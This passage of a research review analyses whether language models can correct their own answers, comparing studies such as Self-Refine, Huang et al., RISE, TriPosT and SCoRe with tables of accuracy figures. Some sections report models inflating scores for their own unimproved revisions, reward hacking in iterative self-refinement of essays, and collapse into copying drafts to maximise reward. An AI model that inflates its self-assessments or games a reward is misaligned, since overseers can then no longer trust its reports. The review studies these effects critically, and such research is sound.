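| Writing with up to 30 required concepts | 44.0 | 67.0 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 23.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 36.0 |
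| Grade-school math | 74.8 | 75.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The conversation figures show how often evaluators preferred the draft or the revision, so GPT-4's reported gain of 49.2 points means that evaluators preferred its revisions in about three out of four comparisons. The math figures instead show the percentage of problems solved, which the loop barely improved.

ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the math drafts was that everything looked good. About 25% of the drafts were wrong, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain from revising rose to more than 5 points.

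Specific feedback helped on some tasks much more than on others. Without any feedback, ChatGPT's score for reversing sentiment fell from 43.2 to 0, but its score for making code faster fell only from 27.5 to 24.8.

### Revising without the correct answers

Huang and colleagues chose reasoning tests on which other studies had reported large gains from revision. Besides GSM8K, they used CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 questions from GSM8K, 1,221 from CommonSenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA. To save money, the researchers gave the other models 200 questions from each of the first two sets, and GPT-4 also answered the 100 from HotpotQA. After its first answer, each model reviewed what it had written and answered again, for up to two rounds.

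The earlier studies had stopped revising as soon as an answer was correct. Huang and colleagues first did the same, then let the model decide whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | Draft | Revision stops when the answer is right | Two rounds without correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
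| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain in accuracy became a loss. Even the 89.7% in the middle column is only 1.8 points above the 87.9% that random guesses among the other four options on CommonSenseQA would have reached in two rounds.

Llama 2 did worst on GSM8K, where two rounds of revision lowered its score from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-4-Turbo's score fell much less. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request for feedback with these two models, and none improved the results. With the best wording, GPT-4-Turbo ended only half a point below its drafts on each test, or one question out of 200.

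### Why the early results differed

The two studies agree on math. *Self-Refine* reported its large gains on other kinds of tasks, where a draft can leave out a requirement or there is no single right answer.

Some of those gains came from weak first prompts. In the writing task, the model had to include every concept on a list. When Huang and colleagues reran it with the original prompts, the first draft scored 53.0% and the revised version scored 61.1%, using seven calls in total. They then moved the fuller instructions from the feedback stage into the first prompt. A single call then scored 81.8%, and revising its answer lowered the score to 75.1%.

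The wording of the request to revise explains some of the losses. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 correctly answers that one can find a snake in tall grass in a field. When told to "find problems" with this answer, it responds that snakes live in other places too and switches to "tropical forest". When asked instead to verify whether the answer is the most appropriate one, it keeps "field".

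With neutral wording and no randomness in the choice of tokens, revising raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.9% to between 76.0% and 76.5%, or one to seven more right answers on 1,221 questions. The fall to 41.8% was therefore mostly a result of the test's setup, but revising hardly helped even after the setup was changed. In another version, only the review prompt asked for reasoning. Revision then raised accuracy from 75.3% to 75.9%, the same score the model got in one attempt when the first prompt asked for reasoning.

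### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for tasks on which revision should work. One was SAT, in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding values that work can be very hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula.

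| Model | SAT, draft | SAT, revised | Share fixed | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 14.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The models made these large gains with almost no harm and without outside information. The gains are less useful in practice, because a short program can check a SAT answer with certainty and prompt the model to try again.

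The gains shrank on harder tasks. Across the tasks in BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, revision helped more where two model judges had rated the answers as easier to check (a correlation of 0.65) and the reasoning as more demanding (0.54). On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. But it changed more than three quarters of its correct drafts to wrong answers, which looks more like guessing again than correcting. In the word game Codenames, the same model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower.

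Other studies also suggest that models have difficulty finding mistakes. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), models that were told where their reasoning went wrong fixed many more answers than they spoiled. On one task, this help would raise an initial accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an initial accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. Both results follow if the model fixes about 44% of its wrong answers and spoils about 7% of its right ones.

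A model may fix fewer of its errors when the prompt includes its own guess about where the error is. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its errors when simply asked to revise, and 15.5% when the prompt included its guess. For a Claude model, the figures were 29.1% and 12.8%. The strongest model in the study, which started at 94% accuracy, fixed only 16.7% of its errors, presumably because the few it made were hard.

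The form of the draft may also matter. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes models that wrote their reasoning in separate steps, picked out the faulty step and started again from there. Without any outside check, they fixed more answers than they broke. Over several rounds, however, they became worse at recognizing right answers among those still under review.

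### How a model can gain 25 points and still do harm

Zhang tested 29 open models on GSM8K, on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and on judging whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations (Corr2Cause). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 cases on GSM8K, 20 of 28 on BoolQ, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

One of the largest gains was that of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, which rose by 25.5 points even though revision spoiled 19.1% of its right answers. Both can be true because the model had so few right answers to spoil:

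| | Number of drafts | Changed by revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 230 | 44 spoiled (19.1%) |
| Wrong | 1,089 | 381 fixed (35.0%) |

The net gain is 337 answers out of 1,319. At the same rates, revision would stop helping a model that started with about 65% of its answers right.

The draft accuracy of 17.4% is suspiciously low. Llama 2, an older model, got 62.0% in Huang and colleagues' test, and several much larger models in Zhang's study also started below 45%. Zhang used different prompts and length limits for different models, and at least one GSM8K run allowed only 256 tokens per answer. Some first attempts may have had too little room for reasoning. If so, the second attempt made up for a restriction that a better first prompt would have removed.

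Zhang also compared five wordings of the request to revise, using 11 models on BoolQ. Average accuracy fell with all five, and it fell least with the neutral wording. When the wording encouraged switching answers more strongly, the number of correct answers changed to wrong ones rose more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

Using a gate to choose which answers to revise sometimes worked much better than revising all of them. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but reached 86.0% with a gate. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't show in every case that the test questions were separate from those used to build the gate.

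### Corrections that only repair the format

In Zhang's tables, the 123-billion-parameter model Devstral fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. Random guessing on these yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, so missing or unreadable answers are a likelier cause than bad reasoning.

In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang measured this effect by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

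change = net corrections where both answers are readable + right revisions of unreadable drafts − right drafts with unreadable revisions

With Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy rose by 14.5 points after revision. Only 0.8 of those points clearly reflect a change of answer. Almost all the rest came from drafts in which the marking program could not find an answer.

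Revising an unreadable draft might also improve its answer, so the researchers ran a second test. They kept the reasoning the model had written before and after revision, and forced the model to end each text with one of the option letters. The gain shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3, so format explains most of the improvement but perhaps not all of it.

The same problem can make revision look harmful. Under the first set of prompts, revisions often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, and revising lowered the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5's MMLU score by 5.3 points. After the researchers shortened the revisions and raised the token limits, most of the unreadable answers were drafts, and revising raised the same model's score by 8.0 points.

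Only the smallest models often made real changes to their answers. The two with 2 billion parameters or fewer changed 7% to 20% of their readable answers in five of six tests, and had a net loss of accuracy in each of those five. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters rarely changed a readable answer, except for short trivia answers, where revision produced a small genuine gain in accuracy.

### Revising compared with trying again

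Huang and colleagues also compared voting over independent answers with debate, in which several copies of a model criticize one another's answers. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and voting 88.2%. They did not make the same comparison for a single model revising its own work.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared revision with voting among independent answers, using three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two math tests. Each model wrote 16 independent answers per question, from which Mirzaei calculated how accurate a vote would be for any given number of generated tokens. Mirzaei then compared each revision method with a vote that used the same number of tokens, counting those in the feedback.

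No revision method reliably beat voting. Even with the largest model, *Self-Refine* and a method that made the model reflect and retry three times scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than voting. If anything, the comparison favored the revision methods, because it didn't count the compute used to read earlier drafts.

Reflexion retries only when the model judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged all of its answers correct, so it never made a second attempt.

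Results for models that reason at length before answering are more mixed. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), voting beat repeated revision on the 30 problems of a 2025 math competition. The prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems in its answer and improve it.

Two other studies support revision. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that a chain of revisions beat voting with the same amount of computation on several open models. In *CoRefine* (2026), revision usually matched or beat a vote over 20 answers while using between a half and a twelfth of the tokens. Both methods use the model's confidence. The first holds a vote among the answers in the chain, weighted by confidence, and the second uses confidence to decide when to stop. A plain loop that accepts the last revision ignores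 confidence, which may be why it does worse.

### Open-ended answers scored by checklist

Voting doesn't work for essays, which people do ask models to revise. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) note that users requested some kind of revision in about a tenth of the queries in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations. They assembled 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, the humanities and math, each with a checklist averaging ten yes-or-no items. GPT-4.1 checks each answer against the list, and an answer passes only if it satisfies every item.

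The researchers gave 34 models up to four chances to revise, with different amounts of help:

| Model | Draft | Revised without help | Revised with the failed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Without help, no model gained more than 2.6 points. A strict pass mark hides partial progress, since an answer that improves from six to nine satisfied items out of ten still fails. Models improved more in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.0.

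Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can make changes but can't identify what to change. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose to 75.8% when it was given the whole checklist, without being told which items it had failed. Models given half of a checklist addressed those items but made little progress on the others.

This conclusion needs some caution. The researchers had models write most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item may reveal part of the solution as well as a fault in the draft. The checklist also gives the model the marking criteria, which were not in the first prompt. As with the writing task in *Self-Refine*, a fair comparison would include a first draft written with the checklist.

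DeepSeek-R1's behavior may help explain why models that check their work while reasoning gain little from another round of revision. After its first answer, its reasoning became about 70% shorter, and it mostly confirmed that the existing solution was consistent instead of looking for a different one.

### Models that overrate their own revisions

Without outside feedback, the model must also be able to tell whether a revision is better. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing the scores six models gave their own work with outside measures of quality. In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. Its draft wrongly described the mice as developing diabetes. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", but kept the error. On a scale where 0 is perfect and −25 is worst,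 GPT-4 raised its score for the translation from −11 to 0, while the human score began and ended at −11.

A graduate student checked 50 translations per model before and after ten rounds of revision. GPT-4 overrated its drafts by 8.1 points on average and its final revisions by 14.6, though the translations had not measurably improved. Part of that increase may come from the procedure, which kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Even an unbiased judge that made random errors would seem more and more generous under this rule, because overrated revisions are more likely to be kept.

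Revision did help GPT-3.5 on the task of including every required concept. Its success rate rose from about 2% to 20% in five rounds, though its own estimate of that rate rose much faster.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in essay editing. One model acted as both author and judge for five rounds, starting from 23 college application essays written by people. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then leveled off, while human scores stalled and then fell. Grammar and punctuation was the only area where people and the judge both saw continued improvement.

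A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so a general preference for its own style can't explain the gap. The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. It was also smaller with GPT-4.

Newer work suggests that the bias doesn't extend to every decision about a draft. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered four mid-sized models small edits to drafts that broke an instruction, such as one to write entirely in capitals. A program had confirmed that each edit fixed the problem. The models rejected 15.3% of the edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of the same edits. The difference could be due to chance, or some of the other models may have been stricter.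 With 85 drafts, the study could have missed a modest bias. It also didn't cover style or argument, where no program can confirm that an edit is an improvement.

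## 2023 to 2024: Training on corrections of the learner's own mistakes

SelFee learned from dialogues in which ChatGPT revised its own answers. In October 2023, Yu and colleagues tested this kind of data on four reasoning tasks with clear right answers. They first trained LLaMA-7B on worked solutions, then on dialogues in which Codex, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, attempted questions and revised its attempts after feedback. The second stage lowered accuracy on every task, from 16.78% to 11.67% on multistep arithmetic, from 28.50% to 19.26% on sorting words alphabetically, from 29.87% to 24.68% on questions about dates, and from 45.78% to 41.67% on logic puzzles.

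When prompted to revise its own answers, the teacher, Codex, improved from 31.3% to 33.3% on the arithmetic and from 81.0% to 85.4% on the logic puzzles. Yu and colleagues think the dialogues failed because small models make different mistakes from large ones. They read 50 wrong arithmetic solutions from each model and classified the first error in each. Codex's second most common error was algebraic, such as rewriting 1 − 2 + 3 as 1 − (2 + 3), while LLaMA's was miscopying a number or sign from an earlier step. A learner that studies Codex's revisions therefore gets little practice at fixing copying errors. Researchers call this mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and the trained model's own mistakes distribution shift.

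The mismatch may be only part of the explanation, because more than half of each model's errors were plain calculation errors. The training loss also seems to have covered Codex's flawed drafts, so LLaMA was learning to write unfamiliar kinds of wrong solutions as well as to fix them.

### Correcting from the first wrong step

Yu and colleagues' own method, TriPosT, starts from the learner's attempts:

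1. The learner attempts a question.
2. If the attempt is wrong, a Python script or text-davinci-003 finds the first wrong step and explains the error.
3. Codex keeps the steps before the error and rewrites the rest.
4. If the new answer is also wrong, the second and third steps repeat, up to a limit. The researchers drop any attempt that never reaches the right answer.
5. They train the learner on the remaining records, then start again with the trained learner, for three rounds in all.

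In one word-sorting attempt, the learner had to order "cole" and "coda". It correctly gave the alphabet positions of their third letters as 12 and 4, but still put "cole" first. According to the feedback, the earlier steps were right but the numbers were not in ascending order, so only the end of the solution needed rewriting. Without the rule about keeping earlier steps, Codex could have written its own solution instead of correcting the learner's.

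The training data also include attempts that were right from the start, followed by feedback that the final response is correct. These "keep" records teach the model when to leave an answer alone. For every 1.5 revision records, the researchers used one keep record and one worked solution, so revisions made up 1.5/3.5, or 43%, of the data. Varying this proportion had a large effect on the logic puzzles:

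| Revision records in training | Questions the model revised | Right after revising | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 52.6% |
| 43% | 23.4% | 8.9% | 48.4% |
| 56% | 20.3% | 7.6% | 45.6% |
| 70% | 59.5% | 31.6% | 45.6% |

The model was most accurate when it hardly ever revised. Arithmetic was similar, with accuracy peaking at 24.3% when the proportion was 20% and the model made no revisions. Yu and colleagues chose a proportion of 43% because the resulting model did revise and still beat the one trained on worked solutions.

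The researchers also changed the loss to weight each token rather than include or exclude it. The weight is 1.5 for the feedback and the revision in a revision record and 1 for everything else. With equal weights, the model never revised on the arithmetic task. The flawed draft keeps a weight of 1, and they report that leaving it out of the loss worked less well. The safe approach is to use drafts only as context, but training on them is probably less risky here because the learner already writes such drafts.

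### How much came from revising

The final scores separate answers that were correct on the first attempt from those that were correct after a revision. The last column is for a version in which the researchers used whatever proportion of revision records the learner's attempts produced, instead of a fixed one.

| Task | Worked solutions only | TriPosT, right at once | TriPosT, right after revising | TriPosT, total | TriPosT without a fixed mix |
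|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 16.78 | 20.83 | 1.67 | 22.50 | 24.33 |
| Word sorting | 28.50 | 27.44 | 2.37 | 29.82 | 30.34 |
| Date questions | 29.87 | 33.76 | 3.25 | 37.01 | 68.83 |
| Logic puzzles | 45.78 | 39.56 | 8.86 | 48.42 | 56.96 |

On arithmetic, about 4 of the 5.7 points gained over worked solutions came from answers that needed no revision. The "right after revising" column counts every revised answer that ended up right, even if the draft was already right, so it overstates the share of answers that revision fixed. This makes all of the gain on the logic puzzles misleadingly appear to come from revising. The share of answers that revision broke can't be calculated from the published figures.

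The version without a fixed mix had the highest total on all four tasks, even though it revised fewer than 1% of its answers by the third round. Yu and colleagues conclude that learning to write useful feedback and a revision is harder than learning to answer correctly the first time. The score on date questions rose sharply to 68.83%, but that test had fewer than 90 questions.

After one round, TriPosT scored 17.17% on arithmetic, about the same as training on worked solutions, and 27.27% on dates, which was slightly lower than with worked solutions. Using the learner's own mistakes avoided the damage that Codex's dialogues had done, but the improvement came in the second and third rounds, which also gave the learner more training than the comparison models got. With the stronger LLaMA 2, most of the benefit disappeared. After three rounds, the model scored 32.0% on arithmetic, the same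 as with worked solutions, and its score on the logic puzzles rose from 70.3% to 72.8%.

### Repairing the learner's programs

The same month, Chen, Saha and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to code in *Personalised Distillation*. The learner writes a program. If it fails a set of tests, ChatGPT receives the program and the error message and writes a correct version that stays as close as possible to the learner's.

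The study compares these repairs with ChatGPT's own solutions to the same tasks, the kind of control that SelFee lacked. These are the results for the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen model on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems:

| What the learner trained on | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's solutions to 10,000 tasks | 32.4% | |
| ChatGPT's solutions to 3,300 tasks that the learner failed and ChatGPT could repair | 31.7% | |
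| Repairs of the learner's programs, without the failed program in the prompt | 34.6% | |
| Repairs, with the failed program in the prompt | 32.4% | 33.4% |
| Repairs with the failed program, plus ChatGPT's solutions without it | 33.8% | 35.5% |

Training the model to give the repaired program as its first answer worked better than training it on ChatGPT's own solutions, by about 3 points. This is probably because a repair stays closer to what the learner would write. Scheurer and colleagues gave the same explanation for their summaries. Training the model to revise added less than 2 points on the second attempt. That attempt also had outside help, because the model saw how its program did on the example tests in the task description and kept any program that passed them.

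Revising helped more on a second set of problems, MBPP. The model trained only on repairs with the failed program in the prompt solved 48.2% of the problems on its first attempt and 52.7% after revising. The model trained on repairs without the failed program solved 45.5% on its first attempt. But ChatGPT had written the training tasks using other MBPP problems as examples, and Chen and colleagues found that some test problems closely resembled training tasks.

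They also trained the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen on repairs of the smaller model's programs. It scored 33.0% on HumanEval, compared with 36.4% when it trained on repairs of its own programs. On MBPP, it scored 8 points lower with the smaller model's repairs than with its own. This supports the view that models should be trained on corrections of their own mistakes.

### RISE: one question, several attempts

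Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, extended the approach to longer sequences of attempts. In their method, RISE, the model answers a math question, receives a fixed message that the answer is incorrect, and answers again with all its earlier attempts in context. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

To make the training data, the learner first attempts each question. In the second round of training it may make two attempts. If it still has no right answer, the researchers add a better one from one of two sources. In the main version, GPT-3.5 reads the attempts and writes five answers, and the researchers keep one with the highest reward. In the other version, the learner itself writes 16 answers and they keep the best. Training then makes this sum larger:

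Σ exp(r / τ) · log p(answer | question, earlier attempts and messages)

Here r is the reward and τ is a constant. If τ were 1, a right answer would count about 2.7 times as much as a wrong one. The researchers also adjusted the weights by the average reward for each question, because easy questions, where most attempts are right, would otherwise dominate. Training on all the data with these weights worked better than training only on successes.

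Llama 2 often failed to follow the format, so before the first round they trained it on dialogues from a more capable model. This stage resembles SelFee's training, so it also tests plain imitation. The table shows Llama 2 7B's results on GSM8K. The second column reports a majority vote over five independent answers, and the third reports a vote over five successive attempts.

| Training | First attempt | Five independent answers | Five successive attempts |
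|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 22.8% | 11.1% |
| Imitating the stronger model's dialogues | 32.9% | 45.4% | 39.2% |
| RISE, one round | 35.6% | 49.7% | 50.7% |
| RISE, two rounds | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| Correct teacher answers from RISE's data, without earlier attempts | 27.4% | 42.2% | 34.0% |

Imitation greatly improved the first answer, but five successive attempts still did worse than five independent ones. Two rounds of RISE then added 4.4 points to the first attempt and 15.8 to the result after five, so most of the gain over imitation came in the later attempts. The last row is close to the control needed for a fair test. Training on the same teacher answers without the learner's mistakes before them produced worse first attempts and a much smaller gain from further ones.

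### Votes, checkers and a message that may be false

In the main result, Llama 2 gained 17.7 points over five attempts, from 37.3% to 55.0%. The 55.0% is the accuracy of a vote that includes the first attempt, and voting improves accuracy even without revision. A vote over five independent answers from the same model gained 13.7 points, which leaves about 4 for revision. The open models also chose their words with a good deal of randomness, which tends to make a single math answer less accurate and leaves more room for voting to help.

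Qu and colleagues report a second set of results in which a program checks each attempt and stops the sequence at the first correct answer. These results should be kept separate from the first set, because stopping this way requires knowing the correct answer. MATH is a set of competition math problems.

| Learner and test | First attempt | Vote over five independent answers | Vote over five successive attempts | Checker stops at a right answer |
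|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% | 68.4% |
| Llama 2, MATH | 5.8% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 35.3% | 50.6% | 59.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 6.7% | 9.5% | 18.4% | 29.7% |

Without the checker, Llama 2 gained 4.6 points on MATH, no more than it did with independent answers. Mistral gained 23.9 points on GSM8K and 11.7 on MATH, and revision clearly beat independent answers on both tests. These models were still weak. Eurus, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in math, reached 66.3% on GSM8K with a vote over five independent answers and no revision training.

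The message between attempts reads, in part, "The answer is incorrect. Please try again." This was true during data collection, because the sequence ended once an attempt succeeded. It is also true at test time when there is a checker, and it then gives the model outside information. Without a checker, the model receives the same message after every attempt, including correct ones, so the message doesn't indicate whether the answer was wrong, and the model has to avoid being misled by it.

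In one example, Ryan plants 2 flowers a day for 15 days and 5 of them don't grow. The model correctly answered that he had 25 flowers. It was then told four times that it was wrong, and answered 25, 35, 25 and 25. Accepting the latest answer after the third attempt would have given 35, while a vote over all five gives 25.

The skill also seems to depend on this prompt. When the researchers instead asked the trained Llama 2 to find the error in its solution and then rewrite the solution, as in *Self-Refine*, accuracy fell from 37.3% to 33.3%.

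### Teaching the model to keep a right answer

RISE's training data contain no examples in which a right answer is followed by another attempt. After one round of training, Llama 2 changed 12.3% of its right first answers to wrong second ones, though this figure fell to 3.9% between the fourth and fifth attempts. Qu and colleagues then tried repeating the right answer at the end of each successful sequence. The model changed only 6.3% of right answers to wrong ones between the first two attempts, but the accuracy of a vote over five attempts fell from 50.7% to 46.2%. Copying is easy to learn, and a model that learns it too well will also repeat its wrong answers. When they instead added a different correct solution, the vote's accuracy rose slightly, to 51.1%.

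Kumar and colleagues found the same trade-off with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH. After the model trained on its own successful revisions, its share fixed was 5.4% and its share broken was 19.6%. Adding keep records cut the share broken to 2.2% and the share fixed to 2.6%, for a net gain of 0.4 points. In their Pair-SFT version, which pairs wrong answers with right ones, adding keep records brought both shares to zero. This is an extreme case of behavior collapse, which the next section covers.

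*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) trained a PaLM 2 model with a variation on RISE that needed less computation. The researchers sampled 64 independent answers to each question and built training examples that placed up to four wrong answers before a right one, preferring wrong answers whose text resembled the right one. Because its training prompts contained only wrong answers, the model changed about 38% of its right answers to wrong ones at the next revision. Average accuracy still rose with each revision, even beyond the four it had trained on. Since a revision could spoil a right answer, a vote or a separate scoring model chose the final answer from all the attempts. With either method, successive revisions narrowly beat independent answers. Revisions alone worked best on easy questions, while a mix of revisions and new independent answers worked best on hard ones.

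### Does the learner need a teacher?

RISE's best results depend on GPT-3.5. In the version where the learner supplied its own better answers, Llama 3 8B's first-attempt accuracy rose from 45.3% to 65.6%. Five successive attempts then added 8.2 points, compared with 7.2 before training, so nearly all of the improvement was in the first answer. Mistral's gain from five attempts shrank from 5.3 points to 2.7. (The paper prints 6.6 for the second figure, which doesn't match its own accuracies.) Voting over independent answers did better than successive attempts, by about 5 points for Mistral and 7 for Llama 3.

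Qu and colleagues attribute this to running only one round, because they lacked the computing power for more. Kumar and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the RISE study, later described such gains as minor. They also noted that correction learned from a teacher doesn't necessarily outperform independent attempts, which fits Llama 2's result on MATH but not Mistral's.

### Whose mistakes?

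One RISE experiment complicates the case for using the learner's own mistakes. Mistral reached 59.2% over five attempts after training on corrections of its own answers, and 62.7% after training on corrections of Llama 2's. Llama 2, however, scored 50.7% after training on corrections of its own answers and only 45.2% with Mistral's. Qu and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's mistakes were more informative and the stronger model's harder to learn from. A weaker model also fails more questions and so produces more corrections. But neither explanation fits Chen and colleagues' study, in which the larger model did worse with the smaller one's mistakes. The RISE results are consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that a weak learner gains less from a stronger model's mistakes than from its own.

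One reason to train on a learner's own attempts is that they contain more errors to correct than a teacher's. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) found this in AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. When the learner had taken the earlier steps, 82.7% to 85.0% of records contained an unresolved error, compared with 14.0% to 19.1% when the teacher had taken them. The study also found that a teacher gave less useful continuations when it had to carry on from the learner's half-finished reasoning. TriPosT reduces this problem by cutting the solution off at the first error.

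Training a model on good corrections of its own mistakes may help it predict corrections without helping it produce them. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a small trial with two Qwen3 models, using 125 and 102 questions. A teacher that could see the solution continued the learner's reasoning from an error, and the researchers trained the learner on continuations that a checker had confirmed. The learner got better at predicting corrections it hadn't trained on, but it recovered from errors by itself less often than a model trained by the same method without the corrections. One version of the training also lowered average accuracy on five tests by 7.25 points for the smaller model and 2.42 for the larger.

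A more recent method still uses the learner's mistakes but does not train it to imitate corrections. In *REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model revises its answer until it succeeds, and each answer along the way is turned into two new prompts, one to improve the answer and one to judge whether it is correct. The model then practices on these prompts with reinforcement learning, which rewards its successful responses. On a set of programming problems, this method scored 6.5 points above reinforcement learning on single attempts and 4.0 points above standard training on whole sequences of attempts. The model received the results of public test cases between attempts, so the gain was in using outside information.

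## From 2024: Reinforcement learning over two attempts

A fixed set of corrections goes out of date as the model improves, because the model stops making some of those mistakes and starts making others. In September 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this with a reinforcement learning method called SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning). The model writes a draft and then, after a general request to correct any error, a revision. SCoRe uses no teacher, and a program marks both answers only during training, so the method aims at intrinsic self-correction.

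### Why fine-tuning on the model's own revisions fell short

The researchers first checked whether supervised fine-tuning would be enough. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write a large number of drafts and revisions for problems from MATH, and made training data from them in two ways. For STaR, named after an earlier method of training a model on its own successful solutions, they kept only the records in which a right revision followed a wrong draft, and ran three rounds of training. For Pair-SFT, the one-model version of Welleck and colleagues' corrector, they paired wrong answers with right ones and ran one round. They also tried both with keep records added. These are the results on 500 test problems:

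| Training | Draft | Revision | Share fixed | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with keep records | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with keep records | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

No version raised the share of answers fixed by even one percentage point over the untrained model. Pair-SFT revised best because it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but its net gain was only 1.8 points, or nine problems.

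To measure how much the models revised, the researchers counted the edits needed to turn each draft into its revision and divided by the combined length of the two texts. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its draft. After training with STaR or Pair-SFT, it made small edits, and often none. This is behavior collapse, in which a model gives its best answer first and then barely changes it. Even so, the STaR model's revisions changed a quarter of all answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

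A separate experiment tested for distribution shift. At several points in its training, the Pair-SFT model revised two sets of drafts, one written by the original model and one it had just written itself. It got better at correcting the original model's drafts (though only slightly on problems outside the training set), but considerably worse at correcting its own. This was probably because it now made different mistakes from those in its training data, rather than fewer and harder ones, since Pair-SFT hardly changed the accuracy of its drafts.

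Reinforcement learning directly addresses distribution shift, because the model trains on drafts it has just written, but it doesn't address behavior collapse.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning also collapses

Kumar and colleagues tried the obvious approach of rewarding the model when its revision is right. They trained only the second attempt and expected the gap between draft and revision to grow. Both attempts improved, since the same model writes both, but the gap didn't grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

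The reward doesn't favor a model that has learned to correct itself over one that writes better drafts and copies them. A model that gets 60 of 100 training problems right in the draft and fixes another 20 has 80 correct revisions, the same as a model that gets 80 right in the draft and copies its answers.

Gemini's poor revisions before training further increase the incentive to copy. It made 30% of its correct drafts wrong and fixed only about 10% of its wrong ones. If it had repeated every draft word for word, its second attempts would have scored 52.6% instead of 41.4%. The quickest way to increase reward is therefore to stop changing answers, but a model that does this produces no successful corrections for training to reinforce.

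### The two stages of SCoRe

SCoRe first gets the model to write revisions that differ from its drafts, then trains both attempts together. In the formulas below, r₁ is 1 if the draft is right and 0 if it is wrong, and r₂ is the same for the revision. Drift₁ and drift₂ measure how far the model's probabilities for each attempt have moved from the original model's.

Stage one makes this quantity larger on average:

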